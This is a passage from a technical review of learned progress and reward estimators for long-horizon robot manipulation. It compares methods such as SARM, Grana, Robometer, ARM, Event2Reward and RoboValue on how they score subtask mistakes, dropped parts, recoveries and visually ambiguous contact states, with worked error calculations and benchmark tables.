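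SARM2's mean squared error across ten tasks was 0.020. It rose to 0.026 with a single gate, and to 0.034 when Chen and colleagues also removed the classifier. The full design cut the error from 0.025 to 0.006 on five common tasks, but only from 0.040 to 0.031 on five unusual ones, such as putting away an umbrella.

SARM2 avoids annotating every new task, but it also goes back to labels based on time. This brings back the label noise that SARM had reduced, so a flat shirt can again have very different labels. Chen and colleagues chose remaining time as the target because they found it easier to fine-tune on robot attempts of varying length. Other kinds of robot, such as mobile ones, would need a new set of primitives.

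### When a later step hides a missing one

When a robot closes an empty drawer, the final image looks much like the end of a successful storage task. An estimator that uses only that image could rate the task as complete, even though the robot never put the object in.

*RoboLongR* tries to prevent this by also training on demonstrations with their segments out of order. For example, if the correct sequence is open, place, close, the altered one is open, close, place, and the target drops to zero from the first displaced frame. The model has no list of prerequisites to check, so it relies on the order it learns from the demonstrations, and its recurrent memory retains evidence of earlier steps.

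The test used 180 held-out demonstrations, each paired with a reordered copy. RoboLongR gave the original a higher average score in 90% of pairs, compared with 55% for ReWiND. As a control, the team replaced a segment with the same step from another successful demonstration, which also leaves cuts in the video. This lowered RoboLongR's average score by 0.05, compared with 0.40 for reordering, so the cuts alone do not explain the drop from reordering.

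The reordered test videos resemble the training ones, so the 90% figure may overstate how well the model would detect a robot that actually skips a step. The zero target also removes credit for opening the drawer even if the drawer is still open, and the paper acknowledges that this target can penalise valid alternative orders and recoveries.

RoboLongR's labels also assign little of the progress scale to early steps. In the first round of training, the target is (t/T)², so with ten subtasks of equal length, the first covers 0.01 of the scale and the last covers 0.19. An error of 0.02 would hide all progress in the first subtask but only about a tenth of the progress in the last. The second round uses the model's own rescaled predictions as targets, which probably keep much of this quadratic shape.

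### What a wrong choice costs in Grana

Cao and colleagues use the formula (k + p)/K for Grana, where k of K subtasks are complete and p is local progress on the next. The formula gives the same value at the end of one subtask and the start of the next, so the estimate doesn't jump if the model switches at the right time.

Suppose, however, that a screw is halfway in and the model selects the next subtask, fastening. If it then reports the insertion's local progress of 0.5 as progress on fastening, the estimate is one full subtask too high. To avoid this, Cao and colleagues set the local-progress target according to the selected subtask:

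- 1 if the selected subtask comes before the correct one
- p if it is the correct one
- 0 if it comes after the correct one

While adapting Grana to a new task, they also train it on the subtasks it selects itself, including wrong ones.

These targets determine the cost of each mistake. True progress is (k + p)/K. If the model selects the next subtask and gives it 0, the estimate is (k + 1)/K, which is too high by

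(1 − p)/K

If it selects the previous subtask and gives it 1, the estimate is (k − 1 + 1)/K = k/K, which is too low by

p/K

Selecting a subtask m places ahead gives an error of (m − p)/K, and selecting one m places behind gives an error of (m − 1 + p)/K. The table lists these errors, measured in subtasks, assuming the model's local estimates match their targets.

| True local progress | Next subtask selected | Previous subtask selected | Two ahead selected | Two behind selected |
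|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 too high | 0.05 too low | 1.95 too high | 1.05 too low |
| 0.50 | 0.50 too high | 0.50 too low | 1.50 too high | 1.50 too low |
| 0.95 | 0.05 too high | 0.95 too low | 1.05 too high | 1.95 too low |

Mistaking one subtask for its neighbour causes the least error in the progress estimate near the boundary between them. This helps because the end of one subtask and the start of the next often look alike, so the model probably confuses them most often there. If the model skips ahead at the start of a subtask, the estimate is off by nearly a whole subtask, and each further subtask skipped adds another.

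The same property means that smoothing the model's subtask predictions adds little error. Cao and colleagues' live system accepts a change of subtask only after several matching predictions. During the wait, progress on the old subtask should stay at 1, so the overall progress estimate is too low only by the small amount of progress made on the new one.

A small error can still hide the end of a subtask. If the model switches to fastening when the screw is 90% of the way in, the estimate jumps to the boundary value and stays there until fastening starts. The error never exceeds 0.1 subtasks, but the estimate doesn't track the final tenth of the insertion, when the screw has to seat properly. If a policy's training weights depend on changes in progress, they also credit the action at the moment of the switch instead of the actions that finish the insertion.

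### Does composition improve the estimate?

Cao and colleagues compared composition with asking a model directly for progress on the whole task. For the nine-step airplane, they adapted Qwen3.5-4B, the general-purpose VLM that Grana builds on, without first training it on other robot tasks. They tested Qwen and GPT-6 on the ten-step red car without any adaptation. Errors are RMSE, measured in subtasks.

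| Model and task | Labelled recordings | Direct estimate | Composition | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, airplane | 15 | 0.462 | 0.382 | 17% |
| Qwen, airplane | 100 | 0.359 | 0.311 | 13% |
| GPT-6, red car | 0 | 1.578 | 0.524 | 67% |
| Qwen, red car | 0 | 4.541 | 3.068 | 32% |

Composition helped in all four comparisons, and it helped GPT-6 the most. Some of GPT-6's gain may come from querying it separately for each part of the problem. The adapted model gained less, and more data could replace that gain, since direct estimation with 100 recordings beat composition with 15.

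Composition couldn't rescue Qwen without adaptation. If progress is spread evenly over the ten subtasks, always answering "halfway" gives an RMSE of about 2.9, which is slightly better than Qwen managed even with composition. The red car results suggest why:

| Selects the subtask | Estimates local progress | Labelled recordings | Selection accuracy | RMSE, in subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0 | 25.4% | 3.068 |
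| Grana | Grana | 0 | 69.5% | 1.380 |
| GPT-6 | RoboMeter | 0 | 86.6% | 0.624 |
| GPT-6 | GPT-6 | 0 | 86.6% | 0.524 |
| GPT-6 | Grana | 0 | 86.6% | 0.494 |
| Qwen, adapted | Qwen, adapted | 15 | 93.3% | 0.502 |
| Grana, adapted | Grana, adapted | 15 | 94.7% | 0.394 |

Without adaptation, choosing the right subtask affected the error far more than estimating progress within it. When GPT-6 selected the subtask, the error ranged from 0.494 to 0.624 depending on which model estimated local progress. The lowest error, 0.494, came with Grana estimating local progress, and it rose to 1.380 when Grana also selected the subtask.

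Selection accuracy counts every wrong choice equally, but the error in the progress estimate depends on how far the chosen subtask is from the correct one. If Grana had confused only neighbouring subtasks, with those mistakes spread evenly through each subtask and perfect local estimates, its 69.5% accuracy would have given an RMSE of about 0.32. Its actual RMSE was more than four times that.

The two figures also limit how large Grana's typical mistake can be. The error can't exceed one subtask when the selected subtask is right, so if both figures cover the same frames, Grana's RMSE on wrongly classified frames must be between 2.0 and 2.5 subtasks. The range is 3.5 to 3.6 for Qwen, and the upper limit is 1.4 for GPT-6. Grana must therefore have sometimes selected a subtask well away from the right one, even though its training gives distant mistakes more weight.

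GPT-6's error of 1.81 subtasks on the eighteen-step Pupgo car probably came from confusing steps that were far apart, because confusing neighbouring steps produces an error of at most one subtask if the local estimates follow their targets. Repeated actions on similar parts could cause this confusion, but Cao and colleagues' figures don't show which steps GPT-6 mixed up.

Adapting Grana with fifteen labelled recordings raised its selection accuracy on the red car from 69.5% to 94.7% and cut its error by 71%. After adaptation, selection accuracy explains less of the difference in error between models. Grana was only 1.4 percentage points more accurate than the adapted Qwen, but its error was 22% lower, which suggests that its remaining mistakes were smaller or its local estimates were better.

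### What composition requires

Someone has to supply the list of subtasks, and Grana's estimate can't include a step that the list omits. If the list goes straight from "insert the screw" to "fit the next wing", the estimate doesn't include tightening the screw as a separate step.

The list also fixes the order of the subtasks. Suppose a robot has to mount four wheels and mounts the third before the second. Grana's targets give no credit for the third wheel while the second is missing. Once the second wheel is on, the estimate should jump by an extra subtask because the third is already finished. A user could supply a different valid order, but would need to know in advance which one the robot would follow.

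Annotation also adds work, though only a modest amount for a single task. In Cao and colleagues' trial, annotators spent 1.1 minutes per minute of video marking subtask boundaries and outcomes, and 1.5 minutes when they also marked poor execution and setbacks. At those rates, fifteen four-minute recordings would take 66 or 90 minutes.

When building SARM's training set, Chen and colleagues discarded demonstrations that lacked the full sequence of subtasks or contained serious mistakes. This keeps the labels consistent, but it gives the classifier fewer training examples of the disorderly transitions that robots produce.

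Grana's formula also assumes that finished subtasks stay finished. Suppose a part installed in the second of nine steps comes loose while the robot is halfway through the seventh. If the model keeps the seventh step selected, the estimate stays at 6.5/9, or 0.72, and doesn't reflect the damage. If the model goes back to the second step, the estimate falls to 1/9, or 0.11, even if the third through sixth steps are still intact. A single position in an ordered list can't represent an assembly with one earlier step undone and later ones still in place.

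## How do estimators score failed attempts, regrasps and recoveries?

A person demonstrating an assembly task usually fits each part on the first or second try. A policy running on its own may miss a screw, grip it at an angle, drop it, reach for the wrong tool, and still finish the task a minute later. Its rollouts therefore contain stretches where true progress stops or falls, and these have more chances to occur in tasks with more steps.

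Training data seldom covers failed attempts, regrasps and recoveries. Chen and colleagues left recordings with serious mistakes out of SARM's training set, and *Robometer* takes most of its progress labels from the time elapsed in expert demonstrations. Adding rollouts labeled by elapsed time wouldn't help, because the labels would keep rising while the robot undid its own work.

### What the curve should do when a screw drops

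Cao and colleagues work through their dropped-screw clip frame by frame. The robot has finished six of the airplane's nine subtasks and is inserting a screw. The last column below shows the calculated value of an elapsed-time label that rises evenly from 6/9 to 7/9 over the clip.

| Time | What has happened | Annotated progress | Elapsed-time label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The insertion subtask begins | 0.667 | 0.667 |
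| 8.3 s | The first attempt is 88% complete | 0.764 | 0.691 |
| 8.33 s | The robot loses the screw | 0.667 | 0.692 |
| 27.3 s | The robot has taken the drill to the empty hole, put it back and reached for the screw again | 0.667 | 0.748 |
| 37.2 s | The second attempt succeeds | 0.778 | 0.778 |

The robot moves purposefully for the 19 seconds between the drop and the second attempt, but the hole stays empty, so the annotated curve stays at 6/9. The elapsed-time label rises by 0.057 in that time, just over half the value of the subtask. A policy trained on this label would get more credit for carrying a drill to an empty hole than for either attempt to insert the screw.

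Cao and colleagues chose to reset the subtask to zero regardless of where the screw landed. This looks about right in this clip. The first attempt was on course to take about 9.4 seconds and the second took 9.9, so the robot had to start the insertion again.

### Rewound video as a substitute for failures

Real failures with progress labels are scarce, so some teams make artificial ones by playing part of a demonstration backwards. ReWiND takes its name from this technique, and *Robometer* also uses it, in roughly these steps:

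1. Pick three moments from a successful demonstration, in order.
2. Play the video forwards from the first moment to the third.
3. Play it backwards from the third moment to the second.
4. Give each frame the progress value of its original position, so that the label rises and then falls.

If the moments are frames 20, 50 and 70 of a 100-frame demonstration, the label rises from 0.2 to 0.7, then falls to 0.5. The labels need no manual annotation, and the model can no longer fit them by tracking elapsed time.

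Chen and colleagues tested how much this helps on real attempts. They fine-tuned a π0 policy to fold shirts, ran it at different stages of its training, and collected 36 rollouts: 12 successes, 12 partial successes and 12 failures. A fixed rule then turned each estimator's curve into a verdict:

- Success, if the final estimate was above 0.8 and the average over the last third of the recording was above 0.6.
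- Partial success, if the recording did not meet that standard but its average estimate reached a threshold. The threshold was the median average among the unsuccessful rollouts, to split them evenly.
- Failure otherwise.

The score is the number of correct verdicts minus the number of wrong ones, divided by 36. An estimator that labels everything a success scores −0.33.

| Estimator | Successes right (of 12) | Partial successes right (of 12) | Failures right (of 12) | Published score |
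|---|---|---|---|---|
| GVL | 0 | 6 | 5 | −0.39 |
| Video-Language Critic | 12 | 0 | 0 | −0.33 |
| VICtoR | 0 | 3 | 12 | 0.00 |
| REDS | 12 | 8 | 7 | 0.16 |
| LIV | 6 | 12 | 6 | 0.33 |
| ReWiND | 12 | 8 | 7 | 0.50 |
| SARM, eight-subtask labels only | 12 | 3 | 5 | 0.11 |
| SARM, five-subtask labels only | 10 | 11 | 11 | 0.78 |
| SARM without rewinding | 12 | 9 | 9 | 0.67 |
| SARM, altered brightness | 12 | 10 | 10 | 0.78 |
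| SARM | 12 | 11 | 12 | 0.94 |

Two of the published scores don't match the counts they are based on. REDS has a published score of 0.16, but its counts give 0.50, which would tie it with ReWiND. The published score for VICtoR is 0.00, but its counts give −0.17.

Without rewinding, SARM had the lowest mean squared error on human demonstrations of any version, 0.008 against 0.009 for the full model. But it misjudged six rollout recordings while the full model misjudged one, so choosing between the two by demonstration error would have selected the worse version. Chen and colleagues explain that the demonstrations contain no deliberate failures, so a model that has only learned to increase its progress estimate does well on them but overestimates the progress of a struggling policy.

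A difference of five recordings is small, and a paired sign test would give p = 0.06 even if the two versions disagreed on no others. The difference in the dish-unloading test was in the same direction, though. Removing the rewound video left the demonstration error at 0.013 but lowered the rollout score from 0.67 to 0.50. Removing it also helped slightly, since the version without rewinding recognised all 12 successful unloadings and the full model missed two.

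Training on rewound video is clearly not enough by itself for an estimator to judge failed attempts correctly. ReWiND trains on rewound video and still misjudged five of the 12 failed shirt attempts, while SARM trained without it misjudged three. The variety of the demonstrations also seems to matter. The version of SARM trained only on the smaller eight-subtask dataset misjudged seven failures, and Chen and colleagues attribute this to how few situations that dataset covers.

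The verdicts depend only on the final estimate and on averages over long stretches, so an estimator could get all 36 right even if its curve never fell when the robot lost its grip on the shirt.

### Labelling the direction of real errors

A rewound video of an insertion shows a gripper pulling a screw out of its hole and carrying it back to where it was picked up. In the airplane clip, the screw slips and the robot goes on to the next tool, which a rewound demonstration of a clean assembly never shows. Mao and colleagues make this objection in ARM, arguing that rewinding is too simple to represent the errors robots actually make.

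They instead have annotators mark stretches of real recordings as progressing, regressing or stagnant, and the model learns to do the same:

1. It receives five frames from the recent past, with the robot's joint positions and the task description.
2. It classifies the change between neighbouring frames as +1, −1 or 0.
3. A separate output gives the probability that the task is complete.
4. To build a curve for a whole recording, the method fixes progress at 1 where the task is complete and adds up the changes for the earlier frames.

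Mao and colleagues trained ARM on 972 recordings of a two-armed robot folding towels, an eight-step task that runs from pulling one towel out of a pile to putting it in a box. The set included 163 recordings of errors and their correction, and the team kept slow attempts that SARM's protocol might have filtered out.

On 50 test recordings, ARM's mean squared error was 0.0014, compared with 0.0059 for SARM. ARM also classified all 12 successes and all 12 failures correctly, while SARM got two successes and one failure wrong. If the task's eight steps count equally towards progress, the typical error is 0.30 of a step for ARM and 0.61 for SARM. ARM's error is much smaller, but an estimator could roughly match it by identifying the current step correctly and always returning that step's midpoint. The comparison would also favour ARM if the reference curves came from the same three-way labels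 that ARM learns from.

The labels are quick to produce. In a study with five annotators, one person could label 250 samples in an eight-hour shift, compared with 100 when marking subtask boundaries. The labels also seem useful. A policy that gave all the towel data equal weight succeeded 62.1% of the time. Weighting the data by SARM's estimates raised this to 78.5%, and applying the same weighting rule to ARM's estimates raised it to 92.3%. A new weighting rule that corrects for the length of each recording brought it to 99.4%.

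The labels don't record the size of a loss. A towel that slips a centimetre and a towel that falls on the floor both count as −1 for as long as the slip or fall lasts. In the airplane clip, the result would depend heavily on how an annotator marked the detour. Suppose each second of progress adds one unit, so the first attempt earns about eight. If the annotator marks one second of dropping as regressing and the rest of the detour as stagnant, the curve keeps seven of the eight units while the hole is empty. If the annotator marks all 19 seconds as regressing, the curve loses 19 units, which removes some of the credit for wings that are still in place. Cao and colleagues raise both problems with adding up changes in this way, and because of these problems Grana's labels combine subtask boundaries with the reset rule.

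### Does training on labelled setbacks work?

*Robometer* includes an example in which a robot drops a marker on its way to a pen holder and the progress estimate falls sharply. Cao and colleagues tested the same model on many more failures, using the released version, a version they trained further with its original kind of target, and one they trained with Grana's setback labels. The table shows how often each version ranks good execution above poor (Q-Rank) and how often its estimate dips at a failure and then recovers (Down-Up).

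| Version of Robometer | Airplane, Q-Rank | Airplane, Down-Up | Red car, Q-Rank | Red car, Down-Up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 69.0% | 57.9% | 44.5% | 68.5% |
| Trained with original targets | 63.9% | 59.7% | 76.0% | 49.3% |
| Trained with setback labels | 83.8% | 70.2% | 87.0% | 84.9% |
| Random scores | 50% | about 60% | 50% | about 60% |

On the airplane, the released model does no better on Down-Up than random scores, so its dips after a dropped part are not evidence that it detected the drop. More training on the original targets didn't fix this. On the red car, that training made the model much better at ranking execution within a subtask but less likely to dip at a failure, as expected from labels that follow a subtask closely but never fall.

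Setback labels gave the best result on every measure, but the strength of the evidence depends on how many failures each percentage is based on. All three Down-Up percentages for the red car match whole counts out of 73, so the test probably had 73 failures. If so, a score of 84.9% is more than four standard errors above chance. The airplane percentages fit a total of about 57 failures, which would put 70.2% only about 1.6 standard errors above chance. The relabelled model clearly responds to failures on the car and perhaps on the airplane.

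### Comparing whole attempts

Failed recordings are plentiful, and the expensive part is deciding how much progress each frame shows. *Robometer* avoids that decision by asking which of two attempts went better. During training, the model receives a task description and two videos of eight frames each, and predicts the better one. The pairs come from three sources:

- Attempts at the same task with different outcomes, such as an expert demonstration and a failure.
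- Videos of different tasks, only one of which matches the description.
- A demonstration and a partly rewound copy of it.

The failures need no progress labels, so the team could include many of them in a training set of more than a million recordings. Expert demonstrations still supply elapsed-time labels, which set the progress scale.

The next table shows what each ingredient added on recordings from laboratories outside the training set. VOC here uses Pearson's correlation with time. The ranking score is Kendall's tau, which measures how well the final estimates rank failed, suboptimal and successful attempts at the same task.

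| Training | VOC | Ranking score | Average gap between successes and failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Progress labels and comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| The same, with failed recordings | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

VOC is nearly the same for all three models, so judging by VOC alone would make them seem equally good, but the ranking score doubles from 0.31 to 0.64. If there were no ties, those ranking scores would mean that about 66% and 82% of pairs were sorted correctly. With progress labels alone, failed attempts ended on average only 0.08 below successful ones, on a scale from 0 to 1.

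An earlier version of the paper, which Cao and colleagues quote, had a similar contrast, with ranking scores of 0.292 for progress labels alone and 0.655 for the full method. The contrast was even starker with an ordinary VLM fine-tuned on RoboFAC, a collection of robot failures and corrections, which reached a VOC of 0.727 but a ranking score of 0.102. Robometer, which was not trained on RoboFAC, had a lower VOC of 0.652 but a higher ranking score of 0.436.

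An estimator can also learn to rank failures properly without comparisons. Cao and colleagues pretrained Grana on their own 200 tasks with setback labels, then trained it on the same million-recording collection with progress labels only. Its ranking score was 0.688, compared with 0.529 without the pretraining and 0.292 for Robometer with progress labels alone. They did not pretrain a version on the same tasks without the setbacks, so it is unclear how much of the gain from pretraining came from the setback labels and how much from seeing more carefully labelled data.

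Ranking whole attempts well doesn't guarantee good progress estimates within each attempt. A training label that marks one towel-folding attempt as better than another doesn't identify which fold went wrong. That may be why the released Robometer ranked attempts well but did no better than chance on the airplane's Down-Up test.

How well it detects failures also varies by task. The test used 100 recordings from a single-armed robot, 70 of them failures. Half of the failures were irreversible errors such as spills, and half were attempts that stalled or stopped early. Its average F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.81, compared with 0.74 for the next best estimator, RoboReward. Its worst task was towel folding, at 0.58. A much simpler baseline that measures only the policy's uncertainty about its own actions did equally well on that task.

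### Comparing moments within one attempt

*Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) also uses comparison, but between moments in the same recording. When a cup slips from the gripper, it is hard to say how much progress the robot has kept, but easy to agree that it has less than just before the slip. The model learns its scale from elapsed-time labels on clean successes, and learns from events such as slips whether its estimate should rise or fall.

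Annotators look for four kinds of event, two in successful recordings and two in failed ones:

| Event | Outcome of the attempt | What training requires of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Stall | success | stay close to its level before the stall |
| Loss and recovery | success | fall below its levels before the loss and after the recovery |
| No further progress | failure | not rise above the last level the robot reached |
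| Unrecovered loss | failure | fall below its level before the loss |

For a loss followed by a recovery, the penalty on a frame in between is

max(0, p − min(a, r) + m)²

where p is the estimate for that frame, a the estimate just before the loss, r the estimate after the recovery, and m a safety margin. Take the airplane clip with a = 0.76, r = 0.78 and an illustrative margin of 0.05. An estimate of 0.75 during the detour earns a penalty of 0.04², or 0.0016, and the penalty disappears at 0.71 or below. Training holds a and r fixed while it applies the correction, so the model has to lower the middle estimate and can't get away with raising the other two.

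An estimate of 0.70 passes just as well as the correct 0.667. The method therefore trains the model only on the direction and minimum size of a setback, and the model's estimate of the actual size depends on what it learned from clean demonstrations. ARM has the same limitation, but this method compares levels instead of adding up changes, so a long detour doesn't keep lowering the estimate.

Under these definitions, a missed grasp is not a regression if the robot never held the object, and moving again after a drop is not a recovery until the robot has restored what it lost. A failed attempt may also keep partial progress. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed events in two passes over each recording, and people annotated the retained recordings without seeing its labels. Its labels matched theirs on the main type of event in 87.56% of 8,146 recordings from one source, so a VLM working alone would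 still have mislabelled many of them.

Nie and colleagues measured the benefit through policies that learned from the estimates. Each real-robot policy trained for 30 minutes:

| Reward | Three precise insertion tasks | Three object-handling tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Success or failure only | 23.3% | 66.7% |
| Robometer | 37.8% | 81.7% |
| Event2Reward | 60.0% | 90.0% |

Event2Reward's gain over Robometer was 22.2 percentage points on insertion and 8.3 on the other tasks. Slips and retries are probably frequent in insertion, so the larger gain there is consistent with better handling of setbacks. But Event2Reward also had a different base model and about 20,000 hours of pretraining video, which could have contributed to the gain.

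A controlled comparison on four simulated tasks removes those differences. All the versions started from the same checkpoint and used the same base model as Robometer. Adding comparisons within a recording to the elapsed-time labels produced better policies than adding comparisons between recordings, and better ones than using either elapsed-time labels or within-recording comparisons alone. This supports the view that a single judgment of the whole attempt loses useful information about when a setback happened. But these figures are all policy success rates, so they don't measure how far the estimate falls after a drop.

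### Telling a recovery from a failed one

Recognising that something went wrong is only part of the job. A robot that has dropped a part and is reaching for it again may or may not get it back, and for several seconds the two cases look the same. Liu and colleagues built RoboValue partly to test this. The benchmark has 15 simulated and 20 real two-armed tasks, with 2,792 test recordings and 3,500 demonstrations for training. Operators used handheld controllers to stage the matched failures for Trajectory Recovery Reasoning, which requires a different curve for each kind of recording:

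| Recording | During the failure | Later work without a correction | During the recovery attempt | Once the outcome is visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error never corrected | falls | does not rise | – | – |
| Successful recovery | falls | – | rises | rises |
| Failed recovery | falls | – | rises | falls |

A separate measure takes the start of the largest fall in the estimate and compares it with the moment the error began.

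The leaderboard combines these measures into one score for failure and recovery. The table lists this score for the 17 models that Liu and colleagues tested without any demonstration of the task. It also lists each model's score for following progress through time and its overall score, which also covers two other abilities. Scores can be negative, so they aren't percentages of recordings passed.

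| Model | Following progress | Failure and recovery | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flora | 81.44 | 15.60 | 52.95 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 89.97 | 12.77 | 48.33 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.15 | 4.75 | 41.94 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.86 | −2.17 | 37.95 |
| Robometer, 4B | 52.90 | 5.27 | 32.83 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 54.28 | 0.30 | 30.64 |
| RynnValue, 4B | 43.36 | −13.33 | 29.64 |
| RynnValue, 8B | 42.59 | −9.89 | 27.63 |
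| TOPReward, 32B | 34.46 | −10.83 | 20.00 |
| TOPReward, 8B | 22.80 | −6.45 | 17.75 |
| ProcVLM, 2B | 29.52 | −3.98 | 12.40 |
| RoboFAC, 7B | 14.99 | 0.72 | 8.96 |
| LIV | 5.73 | 4.49 | 5.72 |
| RoboReward, 8B | 42.83 | −13.20 | 1.77 |
| RoboReward, 4B | 42.88 | −11.24 | 1.71 |
| VLAC, 8B | 18.03 | −26.99 | −3.59 |
| VLAC, 2B | 8.74 | −26.25 | −9.54 |

(The labels 2B to 32B give each model's size in billions of parameters.)

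Ten of the 17 models have a negative score for failure and recovery. The best, Flora, which grades how complete a task is in ordered steps, reaches only 15.60. GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, is the best at following progress but gets only 12.77 for failure and recovery. Each column combines different measures, so a gap between columns doesn't by itself show a loss of accuracy, and the order of the models within a column is more informative. LIV only measures how well an image matches the task description and can barely follow progress, yet it beats 12 of the other 16 models on failures. Several of the models it beats, such as RynnValue and VLAC, learned from distances in time. They may have learned to keep raising their scores through an error, which LIV's matching of images to text doesn't encourage.

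In a second track, each model receives one demonstration of the task. ProcVLM leads that track overall, and a preview of Robo-Dopamine 2.0 has the best score for failure and recovery. Liu and colleagues found that, across both tracks, even models that estimated progress well struggled to recognise an effective recovery.

The leaderboard can't show whether failures are harder to score on long tasks, because it averages the tasks within each domain and then averages the simulation and real-world results. A model that scores dropped parts well on short tasks and badly on long ones can get the same leaderboard score as one that is mediocre on both.

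The expected curves for long tasks are also open to dispute. When a robot fails to pack the first of five items and then packs the other four correctly, RoboValue requires that the estimate not rise while the robot packs those four. An estimate of the share of items packed would rise and therefore fail this requirement. The requirement makes sense for an assembly where every later part depends on the missing one, but much less sense for packing a box.

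Grana's labels could also conflict with RoboValue's test in the other direction. In the airplane clip, the labels stay at 6/9 until the robot regrasps the screw, because reaching for it restores no progress. In RoboValue's test, the correct output rises during the attempt. If the outcome of a recovery becomes visible at the regrasp, an estimator that reproduced Grana's labels exactly would give a flat output for the whole attempt and get no credit for the recording.

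## What do cameras miss in contact-rich and high-precision work?

A camera can show a screw falling onto the table, but a tight screw and a loose one may look the same. Better labels for setbacks can't fix this if the estimator receives only images.

### States that look alike

| Hidden state | What decides it | What the image shows | What an image-only estimator would probably report |
|---|---|---|---|
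| Whether a grasp will hold | Grip force, friction and where the fingers touch | Fingers closed around the part | A rise when the fingers close, and a fall only once the part visibly slips |
| Whether a peg is seated or resting on the rim | A few millimetres of depth | An upright peg at the hole | Nearly complete in both cases |
| Whether a screw is tight | Torque over the last fraction of a turn | A screw head flush with the surface | The same value for a loose screw and a tight one |
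| Whether parts touch behind the gripper | Contact between surfaces that the fingers cover | The outside of the gripper | A guess from the arm's position and the usual order of events |

The last column follows from the design of these estimators and contains no measurements.

Suppose 80% of the pegs that look fully inserted are, and the other 20% rest on the rim with 60% of the insertion done. The estimate with the lowest squared error is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92 for all of them, which is 0.08 too low for a seated peg and 0.32 too high for one on the rim. A model trained only on successful demonstrations would probably output 1 in both cases, because every peg that looked like this in its training data was seated.

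Earlier or later frames can sometimes show whether a step succeeded when the current frame doesn't. Zhang and colleagues describe progress as a hidden state that depends on what happened earlier, so an estimator that uses earlier frames of the peg entering the hole can still count the insertion after the gripper covers it. A weak grasp usually becomes visible when the robot lifts the part, but a loose screw may not show until long after the recording ends.

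An estimator can miss a state like these for three reasons, each with a different remedy:

- No camera records the state. The robot needs another sensor, or an action that reveals the state, such as a gentle tug.
- A camera records it, but the detail disappears when software shrinks the image. A larger image or a crop could restore it.
- The model receives the detail and doesn't use it. The remedy is different training or a different way of querying the model.

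An engineer could find out which reason applies by measuring the true state, for instance with a depth gauge, and training a simple classifier to predict it from the images. If the classifier succeeds on full-size images but fails on shrunken ones, shrinking probably removed the detail. If it succeeds on the shrunken images, the estimator isn't using information it receives. If it fails on full-size images from every camera, that suggests no camera records the state, although the classifier itself might be the problem.

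### Two millimetres in a small image

Suppose a camera covers one metre of table and the software shrinks its image to 224 pixels across, a common input size for vision models. Each pixel then covers 1,000/224 mm, or about 4.5 mm. A peg with 2 mm left to travel is less than half a pixel from its seated position.

That assumes the camera views the peg from the side. If the camera is directly overhead, the peg moves along the line of sight. At a distance of one metre, moving a 50 mm wide part 2 mm further from the camera changes its width in the image by about 0.02 pixels. Ma and colleagues also attributed GVL's low scores on the drawer and gear tasks to an overhead view.

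Shrinking the image makes small movements harder to detect reliably, but doesn't necessarily remove all evidence of them. A shift of less than a pixel still changes the brightness of the pixels along an object's edge. If the peg is 100 grey levels darker than the background, a shift of 0.45 pixels changes those pixels by about 45 levels. That would be easy to detect with a fixed camera in steady light, but in the images a progress estimator receives, shadows, compression and differences in where the parts start can change the same pixels by as much.

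The next table compares some other illustrative set-ups, again for side-on movement.

| Image | Width it covers | Pixels across | Size of one pixel | 2 mm of movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole table, small input | 1,000 mm | 224 | 4.5 mm | 0.45 pixels |
| Whole table, doubled input | 1,000 mm | 448 | 2.2 mm | 0.9 pixels |
| Whole table, large input | 1,000 mm | 1,280 | 0.8 mm | 2.6 pixels |
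| Crop from the large image, resized | 200 mm | 224 | 0.9 mm | 2.2 pixels |
| Wrist camera close to the part | 100 mm | 224 | 0.4 mm | 4.5 pixels |

A crop gives almost as much detail as the large image with a small fraction of the pixels. It has to come from the original image, because enlarging part of a shrunken one adds no information. Something also has to choose the right region to crop, and the estimator still needs a wider view to tell which of several similar screws the robot is inserting.

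A wrist camera gives the most detail, but it moves with the gripper, so a firmly held peg stays still in the image while the hole approaches. The fingers may also cover the last few millimetres of the insertion. The images can't reveal torque or grip force unless something visibly bends, turns or slips.

The calculation shows that lost detail is a plausible problem, but it does not establish that it limits any particular estimator. Liang and colleagues fixed each model's image size in RRM-Bench-1K and did not test whether a larger one helped. They gave the general-purpose VLMs images at their original resolution, while Jev 1.14, a model that chooses between fixed answers, received compressed images of 280 by 280 pixels. These models differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of resolution by comparing their scores.

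### Testing views that don't show enough

RRM-Bench-1K isolates a different problem, a camera pointing at the wrong place. Its 1,117 videos come from policies running on RoboChallenge, a platform that tests learned policies on real robots, so nobody staged the failures. The videos cover 52 tasks on five kinds of robot, with up to three cameras recording each attempt.

The labels separate what happened from what each camera shows:

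1. Annotators write down which conditions earn credit in each task. An object that has to stay in place loses its credit if it falls, while a required action keeps its credit after the robot moves on.
2. They go through each attempt frame by frame and mark completions, failed attempts, losses and recoveries.
3. A program turns these marks into a progress curve that falls when the robot loses a condition it had achieved.
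4. Each camera view gets its own label for whether it shows sufficient, partial or insufficient evidence to judge the task. The totals are 715 sufficient, 374 partial and 28 insufficient.

The progress curve uses whichever cameras show the decisive condition. If a robot puts a part in a drawer outside the wrist camera's view, the placement still counts as progress. If no camera can show whether a condition holds, Liang and colleagues leave it unresolved and exclude it from the scores. The benchmark can therefore measure the error caused by a badly chosen view, but not by a condition that no view shows, such as screw torque.

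The main test checks whether an estimate moves in the right direction from one second to the next. Of the 17,381 changes in true progress, 1,702 are decreases. Failed attempts account for 863 of these, and drops or failed releases for 704. Another 54 follow a placement in the wrong spot, and 15 follow an action that had no effect. Only 66 follow the loss of a condition the robot had already achieved, and these come from seven attempts, so any result for them is tentative.

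In one of those attempts, a robot putting books on a shelf knocks the shelf over at 19.6 seconds, and true progress drops to zero. Liang and colleagues plotted the scores of nine evaluators on this video. Five fell to 0.05 or below, while PRIMO-R1 and VLAC-Cut ended with higher scores than before the accident. Across all losses of this kind, the 8-billion-parameter preview of Robo-Dopamine 2.0 detected 68%, Robometer 55% and VLAC-Cut 15%.

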